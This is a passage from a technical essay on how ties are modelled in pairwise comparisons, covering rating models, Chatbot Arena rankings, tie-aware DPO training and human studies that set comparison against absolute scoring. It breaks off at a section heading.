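Counting each tie as half a win is less noisy but gives the same fitted difference on average, because the better sample still gets its outright wins plus half of the ties. Offering a tie option therefore does not remove the shrinkage if the analyst scores ties this way. To remove it, the analyst has to fit a model in which ties have their own probability.

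The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that judges settle would-be ties by coin flip. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge who followed every faint leaning would produce forced answers that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, with no shrinkage. In the example, that would require choosing the better sample on only 58% of would-be ties. Peirce and Jastrow did better than that on their zero-confidence guesses. Their task was very different from comparing text, but their results suggest that shrinkage from forced choice could be smaller than the formula predicts. Half credit would still shrink the differences by the full amount, because it ignores leanings.

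Shrinkage doesn't change which of two samples scores higher, since a larger true difference always produces a larger fitted one. It matters when someone uses the size of the difference, for example to predict how often one system will beat another under a three-way format, or to decide how strongly to train a language model to favour one reply.

### Ties in Elo and TrueSkill

Elo, the rating system used in chess, updates scores after every game instead of fitting all results at once. It is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, on which a quality difference of 1 equals about 174 rating points. Before each comparison, Elo computes an expected score for player A,

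$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and afterwards it adds $K(S_A - E_A)$ to A's rating and subtracts the same amount from B's. The actual score $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K controls how fast ratings move.

Suppose a chatbot rated 1600 ties with one rated 1400, and K is 32. The stronger chatbot's expected score was 0.76 and a tie scores 0.5, so it loses 32 × 0.26 ≈ 8.3 points and drops to 1591.7, while the weaker one rises to 1408.3. The stronger chatbot would have gained 7.7 points for a win and lost 24.3 for a loss. A tie between two equally rated chatbots would have changed nothing. Elo applies this half credit one comparison at a time and never estimates how likely a tie was. Half a point is a convention, and on public votes for chatbots, some ratings have predicted better when ties were ignored.

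An Elo rating does not include a measure of its uncertainty. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, stores both an estimated skill and an uncertainty for each player. So does Glicko-2, which Zhou and Xu modified for their comparator. TrueSkill assumes that each player's performance in a game is their skill plus normally distributed noise, and that the game is a tie if the two performances differ by less than a fixed margin. This margin works like Rao and Kupper's threshold, except that whoever runs the system sets it in advance from the expected share of ties.

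In TrueSkill, a tie can be more informative than a win. With the default settings, which assume that 10% of games end in ties, a new player starts with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. If two new players tie, both stay at 25 and their uncertainty falls to 6.46. If one of them wins, their ratings move to 29.4 and 20.6, but their uncertainty falls only to 7.17. The tie reduces uncertainty more because it places the two performances within a narrow margin of each other, while a win shows only which player did better. This larger reduction is justified only if the tie means that the performances were close, but TrueSkill would reduce the uncertainty just as much after a tie from a judge who didn't know which medical dose was correct.

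### Rating language models

Most public votes on chatbots come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1.37 million of these votes on 129 chatbots, 20.4% of them ties. They compared the site's own ranking method, which counted a tie as half a win for each model, with 29 others, including the standard Rao-Kupper and Davidson models.

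Rao-Kupper fitted the votes very slightly better than Davidson, but neither predicted ties well. Each has a single tie parameter, so it predicts the same share of ties for every pair of chatbots with the same quality difference. But two versions of one chatbot, for instance, might give nearly identical replies and tie far more often than two unrelated chatbots of equal quality. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each chatbot several parameters of its own and added the two chatbots' contributions to get a separate tie threshold for each pair.

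The table shows the typical error in the number of ties per pair for three versions of Rao-Kupper. Each model was fitted once to all the data and once to 90% of it, with the rest held out for testing. The two columns cover different data, so errors should only be compared within a column.

| Tie parameters | Total parameters | Error when fitted to all data | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
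| One for all pairs | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 per chatbot | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 per chatbot | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Using ten parameters per chatbot roughly halved the error on held-out data. The model with twenty fit the full data most closely but predicted held-out ties hardly better than the model with one. It clearly overfit, since there were only 3,455 pairs to learn from. Ameli and colleagues also report that their method reduced errors by two orders of magnitude. Gains that large were in reproducing each chatbot's overall shares of wins, losses and ties, which is much easier than predicting the results of new pairs.

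The choice of model barely affected the ranking. The rank correlation between any two of the 30 versions was at least 0.96, so they put at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order. The top places were especially stable. Even dropping the ties, which were a fifth of the votes, made little difference.

Some of this agreement has a mathematical explanation. In the Davidson formula, a tie contributes the square root of each system's strength, which is exactly half of what a win contributes on the logarithmic scale. The fitted scores therefore depend only on each system's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes half credit as a common heuristic and a model with explicit ties as more natural. However, if every system meets every other equally often, Davidson and half credit must produce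 the same ranking, though they differ in how far apart they place the systems. Chatbot Arena's pairings are uneven, so small differences in order remain possible.

Even with ties, a model that gives each item a single score can't represent cyclic preferences, such as when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Prompt Perturbation* warns that fitting a Bradley-Terry or Davidson model to such data can distort the ranking, and it removes some comparisons before fitting when a dataset contains many cycles.

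Both approaches remain in use. In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the work of AI agents twice, in opposite orders. If it favoured a different agent each time, they recorded a tie, credited each agent with half a win and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. Such a tie means that the two verdicts conflicted, not that the model judged the results equal. They then rescaled the scores so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 100. Rescaling cancels any shrinkage that affects all score differences in the same proportion, so half credit did little harm for their purpose.

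Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, used the Davidson model to rank 15 language models on how well they propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence. The judge, also a language model, gave one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. Zhong and colleagues converted these verdicts to scores between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores from the two presentation orders. If the judge rated a different side "significantly better" in each order, the average was 0.5, the same as for two ties. The Davidson model also allows only three outcomes, so it needs a further rule to handle a score such as 0.75.

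An ordered logit model handles graded verdicts more naturally. It places cutoffs along a scale of perceived difference, and the verdict depends on where the difference falls relative to them. Three verdicts need two cutoffs, with a tie being the region between them. If the two cutoffs are equally far from zero, the model is identical to Rao-Kupper. Five verdicts need four cutoffs.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to relate human verdicts to those of a language-model judge. It assumes that both depend on the same underlying human preference, but that the language model's verdicts may also depend on features such as the length of a reply. People and language models have separate cutoffs. The method can therefore distinguish a judge that calls more ties from one that favours longer replies, even though either habit would lower a judge's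 agreement with people. Calibrated on a small number of human verdicts, the method brought six language-model judges closer to human ratings on Chatbot Arena and one other benchmark.

### Training language models on ties

Developers also use comparisons to train language models, where the size of a quality difference matters more than it does in a ranking. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains more than 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies, each with a winner. In one, someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The winning reply asks what kind of running interests them, and the losing reply asks what kind of program they want. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis in which ten models trained to predict the human choices gave this pair an average score difference of 0.003. Forcing a choice between such replies may teach a model to prefer something that no judge cared about.

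Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on comparisons. It gives each reply a reward based on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y)}{p_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

The difference between two rewards replaces the quality difference in Bradley-Terry, and training increases the reward difference in favour of the winner. The setting β controls how strongly the method discourages the model from moving away from the original model. Bradley-Terry has no outcome for ties, so developers usually discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 removed pairs with similar replies before this stage of training.

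Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, so that training on a tie pushes the difference in rewards towards zero. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst versions as a pair with a clear winner, and the two different versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO and then, for each text, treated the pair with the smallest difference in reward as tied. They set the tie parameters so that two equally good replies would tie half the time.

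Adding the tied pairs made performance worse with ordinary DPO, where the slightly higher-scoring reply was treated as the winner, but not with Rao-Kupper or Davidson. The tie-aware models performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs. The ties therefore did not make the best models noticeably better at translating or summarising, but the tie-aware models stayed closer to the original model, which is useful because developers often want a model to change as little as possible for a given improvement.

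The clearest benefit of training on ties was in recognising them. On 7,960 new translation pairs, half of them tied, Chen and colleagues used the trained models' rewards to predict which pairs were ties. With the Rao-Kupper rule and the weakest setting of β, the model trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs but just 33% of the ties, while the tie-aware model identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. When two translations were nearly equal, the model trained only on clear pairs usually gave one of them a probability close to 100% of being better. Discarding ties had removed such pairs from its training data.

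The translation ties came from an automatic metric and the summary ties from a trained model, not from human judges. Chen and colleagues knew of no large preference dataset with human ties, and they point out that instructions to annotators usually rule out ties.

Liu and colleagues had the same problem and tried two solutions. One was to correct for shrinkage in data without ties. They assumed a value of θ, used their formula to adjust the differences during training, and measured how often the trained model ranked the human-preferred reply higher. For a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with θ = 5. For a larger model, the corrected version won about 56% of comparisons according to one language-model judge and 54% according to another, excluding those where the judge found neither reply better.

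Removing shrinkage probably did not cause the improvement. With θ = 5, judges would call a tie on 58% of pairs with a quality difference of 1, which seems far too many for this dataset. The published procedure also appears to increase shrinkage. It enlarges the model's current quality difference before comparing it with the labels, so training can stop while the original difference is still too small. In the example with θ = 2 and a true difference of 1, the procedure would settle at about 0.80, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.90. The correction may have helped for some other reason, such as making the model less sensitive to noisy labels.

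Liu and colleagues also had language models label ties in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2% of the data. These were too few to affect training on the full dataset, so the researchers built smaller training sets with a higher share of ties. They then compared a tie-aware version of DPO with the ordinary version, and the language model that had not labelled the ties served as the judge. The tie-aware version did better as the share of ties rose, and its advantage was clearest when the training set contained only ties.

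If every pair in the training set is a tie, the tie-aware version of DPO does not train the model to prefer either reply, so the model should stay close to the original. Ordinary DPO trains on the same pairs as if each had a real winner. The tie-aware version may therefore do better in this case only because leaving a model almost unchanged is better than training it on nearly arbitrary preferences.

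## Human studies that set comparison against absolute scoring

A statistical model can correct for some of a judge's habits, but it can't recover information the judge never gave. Supporters of comparison argue that people give better information when they compare samples than when they score them one at a time. Judges who compare don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means. Their standards are less likely to drift over a long session, because they always have the other sample as a reference. They can also notice small differences between samples that would both have scored a 4.

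Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, explain how scores can misrepresent what judges prefer. If one judge spreads scores from 0 to 100 and another keeps them between 40 and 60, the first judge's preferences count for about five times as much in the average. Giving everyone the same scale doesn't fix this unless the judges also agree on which outputs deserve the highest and lowest scores. They might agree for translation, where they can see a correct version, but are unlikely to for stories. Whole-number grades can also rank a worse system higher. If judges round up, a system whose stories are all worth 4.0 gets an average grade of 4. A system whose stories are worth 3.1 half the time and 4.1 the other half gets 4s and 5s, which average 4.5, even though its stories are worth only 3.6 on average.

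Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also had people judge stories by human writers and four sizes of GPT-3, expecting five preferences, mostly for larger models over smaller ones. Grades from 1 to 5 recovered two of them. All five appeared when judges instead read some output from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to the other. This is good evidence for comparing whole systems, but the judges did not compare single samples.

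The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave comparison its early mathematical form in 1927, in the law of comparative judgment. Like the indecision model, it assumes that each sample produces a noisy impression, but the judge always prefers the sample with the stronger one:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

Here μ is a sample's average impression, σ is how much the impression varies, and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. The indecision model sets both σs to 1 and ρ to 0. If A's μ is higher by 0.5, a judge prefers A 64% of the time under these settings, or 79% of the time if ρ is 0.8 instead.

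Side-by-side viewing could raise ρ, because a judge's generous mood or dislike of the topic shifts both impressions the same way, and the shift cancels. Absolute scoring can get some of the same benefit if one judge scores both samples in one sitting, since subtracting one score from the other also removes the effect of mood. Comparison should therefore help most when it replaces scores given by different judges, or by the same judge far apart in time.

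### Fluency and clarity

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, judges scored texts one at a time. In the other, different judges saw two texts together and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The texts were Wikipedia introductions in which a program had chosen how to refer to people, weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short descriptions that pick out one picture from a set, such as "the small blue fan". Most of the judges were linguistics students.

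The table gives Kendall's W for agreement between judges and the number of system pairs with a statistically significant difference. The second column shows how many times each judge saw each system's output, which is determined by the number of trials.

| Texts and criterion | Views per judge, scoring / comparing | Agreement, scoring | Agreement, comparing | Significant differences, scoring | Significant differences, comparing |
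|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 3 / 3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 3 / 3 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 2 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 2 / 10 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Pictures, clarity | 14 / 28 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | 14 / 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

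Comparison improved agreement on clarity in every experiment but barely improved agreement on fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that judges find clarity harder to rate on a scale than fluency. The extra significant differences found with comparison are weaker evidence in its favor, because the forecast experiment used 2.5 times as many trials for comparison as for scoring, and the picture experiment used 3.5 times as many. Only the Wikipedia experiment used equal numbers, and comparison did better there on clarity but worse on fluency. Belz and Kow think the fluency result may be due to their design, which compared each system only with the human-written original.

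The Wikipedia experiment also measured how consistently judges repeated their own judgements, which is the closest these studies come to testing whether judges' standards drift. Self-consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.69 for clarity and stayed at about 0.71 for fluency.

When judges scored the picture descriptions for clarity, scores varied more between judges than between systems. The variation between judges was no longer significant when they compared descriptions in pairs. This is almost guaranteed, because a judge's strictness affects both descriptions in a pair equally. The judges who scored fluency also differed greatly in strictness, but their rankings of the systems agreed with each other about as well as those of the judges who compared. Correcting each judge's scores for strictness would probably have solved much of the problem without any comparisons.

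### Translation and side-by-side error marking

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats in which professional translators judged translations, with 8 translators for Chinese to English and 10 for English to German. In point-wise error marking, a translator read one translation, highlighted each error and labelled its type and severity, and a formula turned the errors into a score. Side-by-side error marking was the same task with two translations shown together. In side-by-side ranking, the translator marked no errors and judged one translation "much better" or "better" than the other, or the two "about the same". The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats.

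The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. They measure how much translators agreed on which translation was better or whether the two tied. Under error marking, a tie means the two scores were equal. "Systems separated" is the number of pairs of translation systems, out of ten, that differed significantly at the 5% level.

| | Point-wise error marking | Side-by-side error marking | Side-by-side ranking |
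|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Systems separated | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Time per translation | 1 | about 1.2 | about 0.4 |

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side formats did not significantly increase agreement among these experts. The formats more clearly helped translators mark an error consistently when it occurred in both translations. For Chinese to English, translators highlighted such errors in the same way 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them together. Inconsistent marks are unfair to one of the systems, although consistency does not guarantee that the marks are correct. Inconsistency also helps explain why point-wise marking produced the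 fewest ties, because two equally good translations get different scores if a translator notices a shared mistake in only one of them.

Simple ranking separated the most systems and took well under half the time. For one pair of English-to-German systems, it gave the opposite order from both kinds of error marking, but the difference under ranking was not significant and 37% of the verdicts were ties.

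Agreement was low partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 among eight people who judged which of two captions better matched its image, but many of those pairs differed widely in quality. A high kappa on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a format performs on close ones.

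### Ranking several outputs at once

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested RankME, a format between scoring and pairwise comparison. Crowd workers judged 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, with three workers per output. Some used a 6-point scale. Others used magnitude estimation, in which a worker sees a reference text with a fixed number and gives double that number to a text that seems twice as good. In RankME, workers also used magnitude estimation, but they saw the outputs of all the systems together.

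When workers judged each criterion in a separate task, agreement on overall quality was 0.41 with the 6-point scale, 0.60 with magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. For naturalness, the figures were 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42. Agreement on whether the text contained the right information was about 0.8 with all three formats. Most of the improvement in agreement on quality came from magnitude estimation, in which workers compared each output with a reference text but did not see the outputs together.

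The format mattered less than whether workers judged one criterion at a time. When they judged all three criteria in a single task, agreement on quality when workers used RankME fell from 0.68 to 0.10. In that setup, the ordinary 6-point scale gave the best agreement on information, 0.93 compared with 0.72 for RankME.

Novikova and colleagues also reduced the RankME numbers to wins, losses and ties and ran TrueSkill on them, which gave the same rankings of the three systems. The organisers of the larger E2E NLG Challenge adopted this combination of RankME and TrueSkill, collecting 2,979 five-way rankings for quality and 4,239 for naturalness (*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, 2018). Each criterion had a clear winner, but the rankings could not separate the systems in the next group, which numbered 11 for quality and 13 for naturalness.

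### Four ways to judge an image

*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) used ten photographs, each in its original version, at three levels of compression and at three levels of sharpening. Seventeen people rated images from "bad" to "excellent", with each image shown either alone or alongside the original. Eleven people compared two versions, either by forced choice or with a slider that also recorded how large the difference seemed. Everyone repeated the task three times on different days.

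Mantiuk and colleagues measured sensitivity by dividing the average difference between two versions by the variation in the scores. Forced choice was significantly more sensitive than either kind of rating. An experimenter would need 66 measurements with single-image ratings, or 29 with forced choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference between the upper two compression levels. For the lower two levels, the numbers were 38 and 26.

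Each forced-choice measurement drew on several comparisons, because a sorting algorithm decided which images to show next and an image's score was its place in the final order. Even so, most observers could sort 63 sets of six versions in half an hour but rate only 32, partly because the rating method showed each image for a fixed three seconds. For one sailing scene, however, the lower two compression levels looked so alike that forced choice would have needed 2,736 measurements, even more than single-image rating.

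The slider allowed a tie, since observers could leave it at zero. It was no more sensitive than forced choice, and the difference between the two methods was not significant. But observers also had to judge the size of the difference between images, which made the task slower, and the sorting algorithm put tied images in random order. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a plain tie option. The experiments by Belz and Kow and by Song and colleagues don't isolate it either, because they allowed ties or "no preference" in every comparison.

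### How much of the gain comes from pooling

Zhou and Xu's kappas of 0.53 for scoring and 0.76 for comparison show a much larger gap than the one between the translators' formats. But each comparison grade pooled four verdicts. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, estimates what pooling alone can do. If one verdict has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k verdicts has reliability

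$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Four pooled verdicts reach a reliability of 0.76 if each one has a reliability of only 0.44, which is lower than the 0.53 for a direct score. The formula applies to correlations and only roughly to kappa. It also overstates the effect of pooling here, because one judge's four verdicts all reflect that judge's taste. Even so, pooling could account for the whole gap.

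The small number of samples is another weakness. With two judges and 20 samples, each kappa would have a standard error of more than 0.1, so a gap of 0.23 could easily be chance. More judges would reduce that error, but not the risk that one set of 20 samples was easier to judge than the other. Zhou and Xu used scores for their main human evaluation, partly because they thought pairwise human judgements would favour their comparison-based method.

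Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings has a similar problem, but its data also allow single judgements to be compared. Each expert gave a painting one rating per criterion but compared it with about 24 others, so the comparison rankings agreed more partly because they pooled more judgements. To compare single judgements, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into three-way verdicts on the same pairs. The painting an expert had rated higher won, and equal ratings made a tie. Kappa was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. Agreement was higher for the real comparisons in 12 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

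This is the best evidence that a single comparison is more consistent than a pair of scores, although the experts always rated the paintings first and so already knew them when comparing. The advantage is a modest 0.07. For the translators, the equivalent advantage of ranking over point-wise error marking was 0.02 or less.

The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study also differed in how often they called a tie, from never to 25.7% of the time, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that excessive ties hide real differences. But an expert who calls a tie automatically disagrees with everyone who names a winner, so the lower agreement doesn't show that the ties were mistakes.

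### The dispute over adaptive comparative judgement

Researchers in educational assessment have argued about how far to trust the reliability of pooled comparisons. In comparative judgement, teachers compare pairs of essays instead of marking each one against a list of criteria, and a statistical model converts their judgements into scores. Song and colleagues cite several studies in which this method made teachers' assessment of writing more consistent and accurate. One is a 2012 paper by Pollitt, a leading advocate of adaptive comparative judgement, in which software pairs essays whose current scores are close because comparing essays of very different quality adds little information.

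Supporters reported very high reliability for the adaptive method, using a coefficient that measures how much of the spread in scores is not due to error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{observed variance} - \text{error variance}}{\text{observed variance}}$$

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to argue that adaptive pairing inflates this coefficient. If every essay is equally good and the judges choose winners at random, adaptive pairing matches essays that won by luck with each other, and their further wins count as victories over strong opponents. The scores spread apart, and the formula counts much of the spread as real differences in quality.

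This objection applies to choosing pairs adaptively, not to comparison itself. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing pairs at random, or check for it by splitting the judges into two groups and correlating the groups' separate rankings. Zhao and colleagues split their experts this way and gave them all the same pairs. The average correlation between halves was 0.84 for comparisons and 0.76 for ratings, so comparison can keep an advantage without adaptive pairing, though pooling still contributes to that advantage.

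### What comparison costs

The number of possible pairs among n samples is n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for 10 samples and 1,225 for 50. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 pairs for each type of painting, and their experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. More raters might have been a better use of the time. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with that of all five experts. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and correlated 0.91 with the five-expert ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, and three experts resemble a group of five more than one does, but the difference in time is large.

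Sorting and skill ratings reduce the number of pairs to be judged by assuming that preferences aren't circular, but Mantiuk and colleagues warn that circular preferences are common when images are similar. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples were inconsistent, far below the 25% that would be circular if forced choices were made at random.

Comparisons also can't show whether the winner is good, so Zhao and colleagues fixed the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They then computed scores with both Elo and a Davidson model. The two sets differed by 0.16 points on average on the 1-to-5 scale, and by 0.28 without those paintings.

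Side-by-side viewing may also make superficial differences seem important. None of these studies tested that directly, but one of Song and colleagues' results could be an example. For two Chinese-to-English systems with very similar wording, simple ranking showed a highly significant difference while both kinds of error marking showed none. The translators may have noticed a real difference in quality that a list of errors misses, or they may have given too much weight to small differences in phrasing. Agreement in the side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest passages, which suggests that long texts are hard to compare.

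Pairwise comparisons can also hide rare but severe failures. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may reject a system that occasionally fails catastrophically, even if it wins most comparisons. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, showed how comparisons can hide such failures, using automatic measures instead of human judges. They added long random strings to 5% of each system's outputs. The best system's average edit distance, which counts the changes needed to reach a correct text, rose from 162 to 273, worse than the undamaged second-best system's 230. The damaged system still stayed well ahead in a Bradley-Terry ranking, because each ruined output counted as only one loss per comparison.

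Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that when quality is easy to define, average scores rank systems more stably than pairwise comparisons and need less data. They recommend comparisons for tasks such as text generation, where quality is harder to define. Ties slow comparisons down, but in a simulation that gave half credit for ties, the comparison ranking still correlated at about 0.8 with the ranking by average score when half of the outcomes were ties.

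One of Levtsov and Ustalov's experiments shows how ties can stop trivial differences from deciding a ranking. Nine programs estimated the probability that a comment was toxic, and the program closer to the right answer won each comparison. The least accurate program came first because it always answered exactly 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it beat a rival that was also right but answered 0.99. Levtsov and Ustalov then rounded every answer to 0 or 1, which turned 88% of comparisons into ties. The least accurate program fell to last, and the correlation between the comparison ranking and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93. But when they applied the same method to reviews with five levels of sentiment, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.69, so the rounding probably removed useful differences as well as trivial ones.

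## Human experiments with and without a tie option

Jenadeleh and colleagues tested the tie option in the dot-counting experiment mentioned earlier. They asked 254 crowd workers which of two images contained more black dots. Each worker answered 40 times with only "left" and "right" as options and was told to guess when undecided. Each also answered 40 times with "not sure" as a third option.

One image in every pair had 300 dots. The other had between 302 and 340, in steps of two, and each of these counts appeared once on each side in each format. Workers saw the images for five seconds and then had three more seconds to answer. Every image had a new random pattern, and each worker did the formats in random order. Each format also included ten very easy questions, with 300 dots against about 450. The researchers dropped 19 workers who got three or more easy questions wrong or skipped five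 or more questions overall, leaving 235.

Jenadeleh and colleagues wanted to learn about judgements of image quality, but they used images of dots instead of photographs so that anyone could check the correct answer by counting. With photographs, the correct answer is uncertain because light compression can remove visual noise and make a photograph look better than its original. The dot images also differ in only one relevant respect, whereas one story may have the better plot and another the better prose.

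The task is much simpler than judging generated samples, where readers can reasonably disagree. The dot counts always differed, so "not sure" was never the correct answer. The experiment therefore tests ties that express uncertainty, not ties between equally good samples.

### What improved with a "not sure" answer

After each format, the workers filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that measures workload on six scales from 0 to 100. The researchers also fitted a curve to the share of correct answers at each dot count, giving half credit for "not sure". The just noticeable difference is the number of extra dots at which this curve reaches 75% correct.

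| Measure | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, median | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Overall workload, median | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Deviance of the fitted curve (lower is better) | 37.00 | 23.31 |
| Rank correlation with the true dot counts | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Just noticeable difference, in dots | 25.18 | 27.10 |
| Width of its 95% confidence interval | 3.11 | 3.40 |

The evidence that the tie option made the task easier is weak. Mental demand fell by 2.5 points (p ≈ 0.03), but the other five scales and overall workload did not change significantly. If the two formats felt exactly the same, at least one of six independent scales would still reach that level of significance about 16% of the time.

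The curve fitted the answers better when "not sure" was available, and the share of correct answers correlated more strongly with the dot counts. Jenadeleh and colleagues describe the improvement in fit as large (effect size 0.98), the improvement in correlation as medium (0.79), and the difference between the two just noticeable differences as huge (2.29).

These labels are misleading because the reported effect sizes are closer to counts of standard errors. An effect size normally divides an average difference by how much the difference varies from person to person. Here the researchers resampled their 235 participants 1,000 times, recalculated each measure each time, and divided by the variation between samples. That variation shrinks as a study gets bigger, so the "effect size" would grow with more participants even if the tie option helped each person no more. The gains in fit and correlation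 are each about one standard error or less, which chance could easily produce. The change in the just noticeable difference, at 2.29, is better supported.

The published counts are another reason for caution about the first two gains. Under forced choice, participants' accuracy was oddly low at 336 dots, at 78%, compared with 82% at 334 and 85% at 338. That one dot count contributes about 9.5 of the 37.00 points of deviance under forced choice, but only about 1.9 of the 23.31 points with "not sure", so it accounts for more than half of the gap in fit.

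The dip at 336 dots also accounts for most of the gap in correlation. When the 20 dot counts are ranked by how often people answered correctly, forced choice puts 13 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order, and the format with "not sure" puts 9 in the wrong order. Without the 336-dot count, the totals are 8 and 7. Everyone saw different dot patterns, so a single confusing image can't explain the dip. It was probably bad luck, and it was too large for the extra noise from guessing to explain.

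With the "not sure" option, the estimate of the just noticeable difference was larger and slightly less precise. Giving half credit for "not sure" assumes that people would have been right on half of those pairs. If they would have done better, half credit lowers the curve and moves the 75% point to a larger difference. Jenadeleh and colleagues leave open which estimate is more accurate.

### How often forced guesses were right

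The same counts roughly indicate how people answered under forced choice when they would otherwise have said "not sure". After exclusions, each format had 9,332 answers. Under forced choice, 6,695 were right and 2,637 were wrong. With the "not sure" option, 6,092 were right, 2,309 were wrong and 931 were "not sure". Accuracy was therefore 71.7% under forced choice and 70.3% with the option, counting each "not sure" as half right.

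Forced choice produced 603 more right answers. If removing the option changed nothing except that people had to answer the pairs they would have called "not sure", they were right on 603 of 931 would-be ties, or about 65%. This is a rough inference from totals, not a result the researchers report, and nobody observed the same pair being answered both ways. If all the answers were independent, the 95% range would be about 51% to 78%.

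| Dots in the fuller image | Right, forced choice | Right, with half credit | "Not sure" | Implied accuracy on would-be ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302–310 | 58.8% | 57.4% | 13.1% | 61% |
| 312–320 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 11.5% | 55% |
| 322–330 | 78.4% | 75.2% | 8.6% | 86% |
| 332–340 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 6.6% | 63% |
| All | 71.7% | 70.3% | 10.0% | 65% |

The figures in the last column are too noisy to show a trend, with margins of error between about 20 and 35 percentage points. But all four are above 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that undecided judges choose at random.

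The guesses were 65% accurate, so the tie option saved no judgements. If they had been coin flips, it would have saved about 12% of the judgements needed for a given precision. The break-even accuracy for these data, calculated as it was earlier for Peirce and Jastrow's weights, is about 61%, so forced choice was slightly more efficient. About 104 answers with the tie option give as much information as 100 forced answers. That difference is far too small to matter, so the two formats were probably about equally informative about which image had more dots.

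A figure of 65% is also higher than one might expect if people were choosing on a slight preference. If everyone said "not sure" only when their impression was very close to balanced, as signal detection theory assumes, those impressions would favor the right image only about 52% of the time. A minority who said "not sure" very often could raise this to the high fifties, because they would be saying it about some fairly clear pairs. People may also have looked harder when they knew they would have to choose. In that case, the tie option lost some information by letting them look less carefully, and the assumption behind the 65% is wrong.

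### Salt water and chest X-rays

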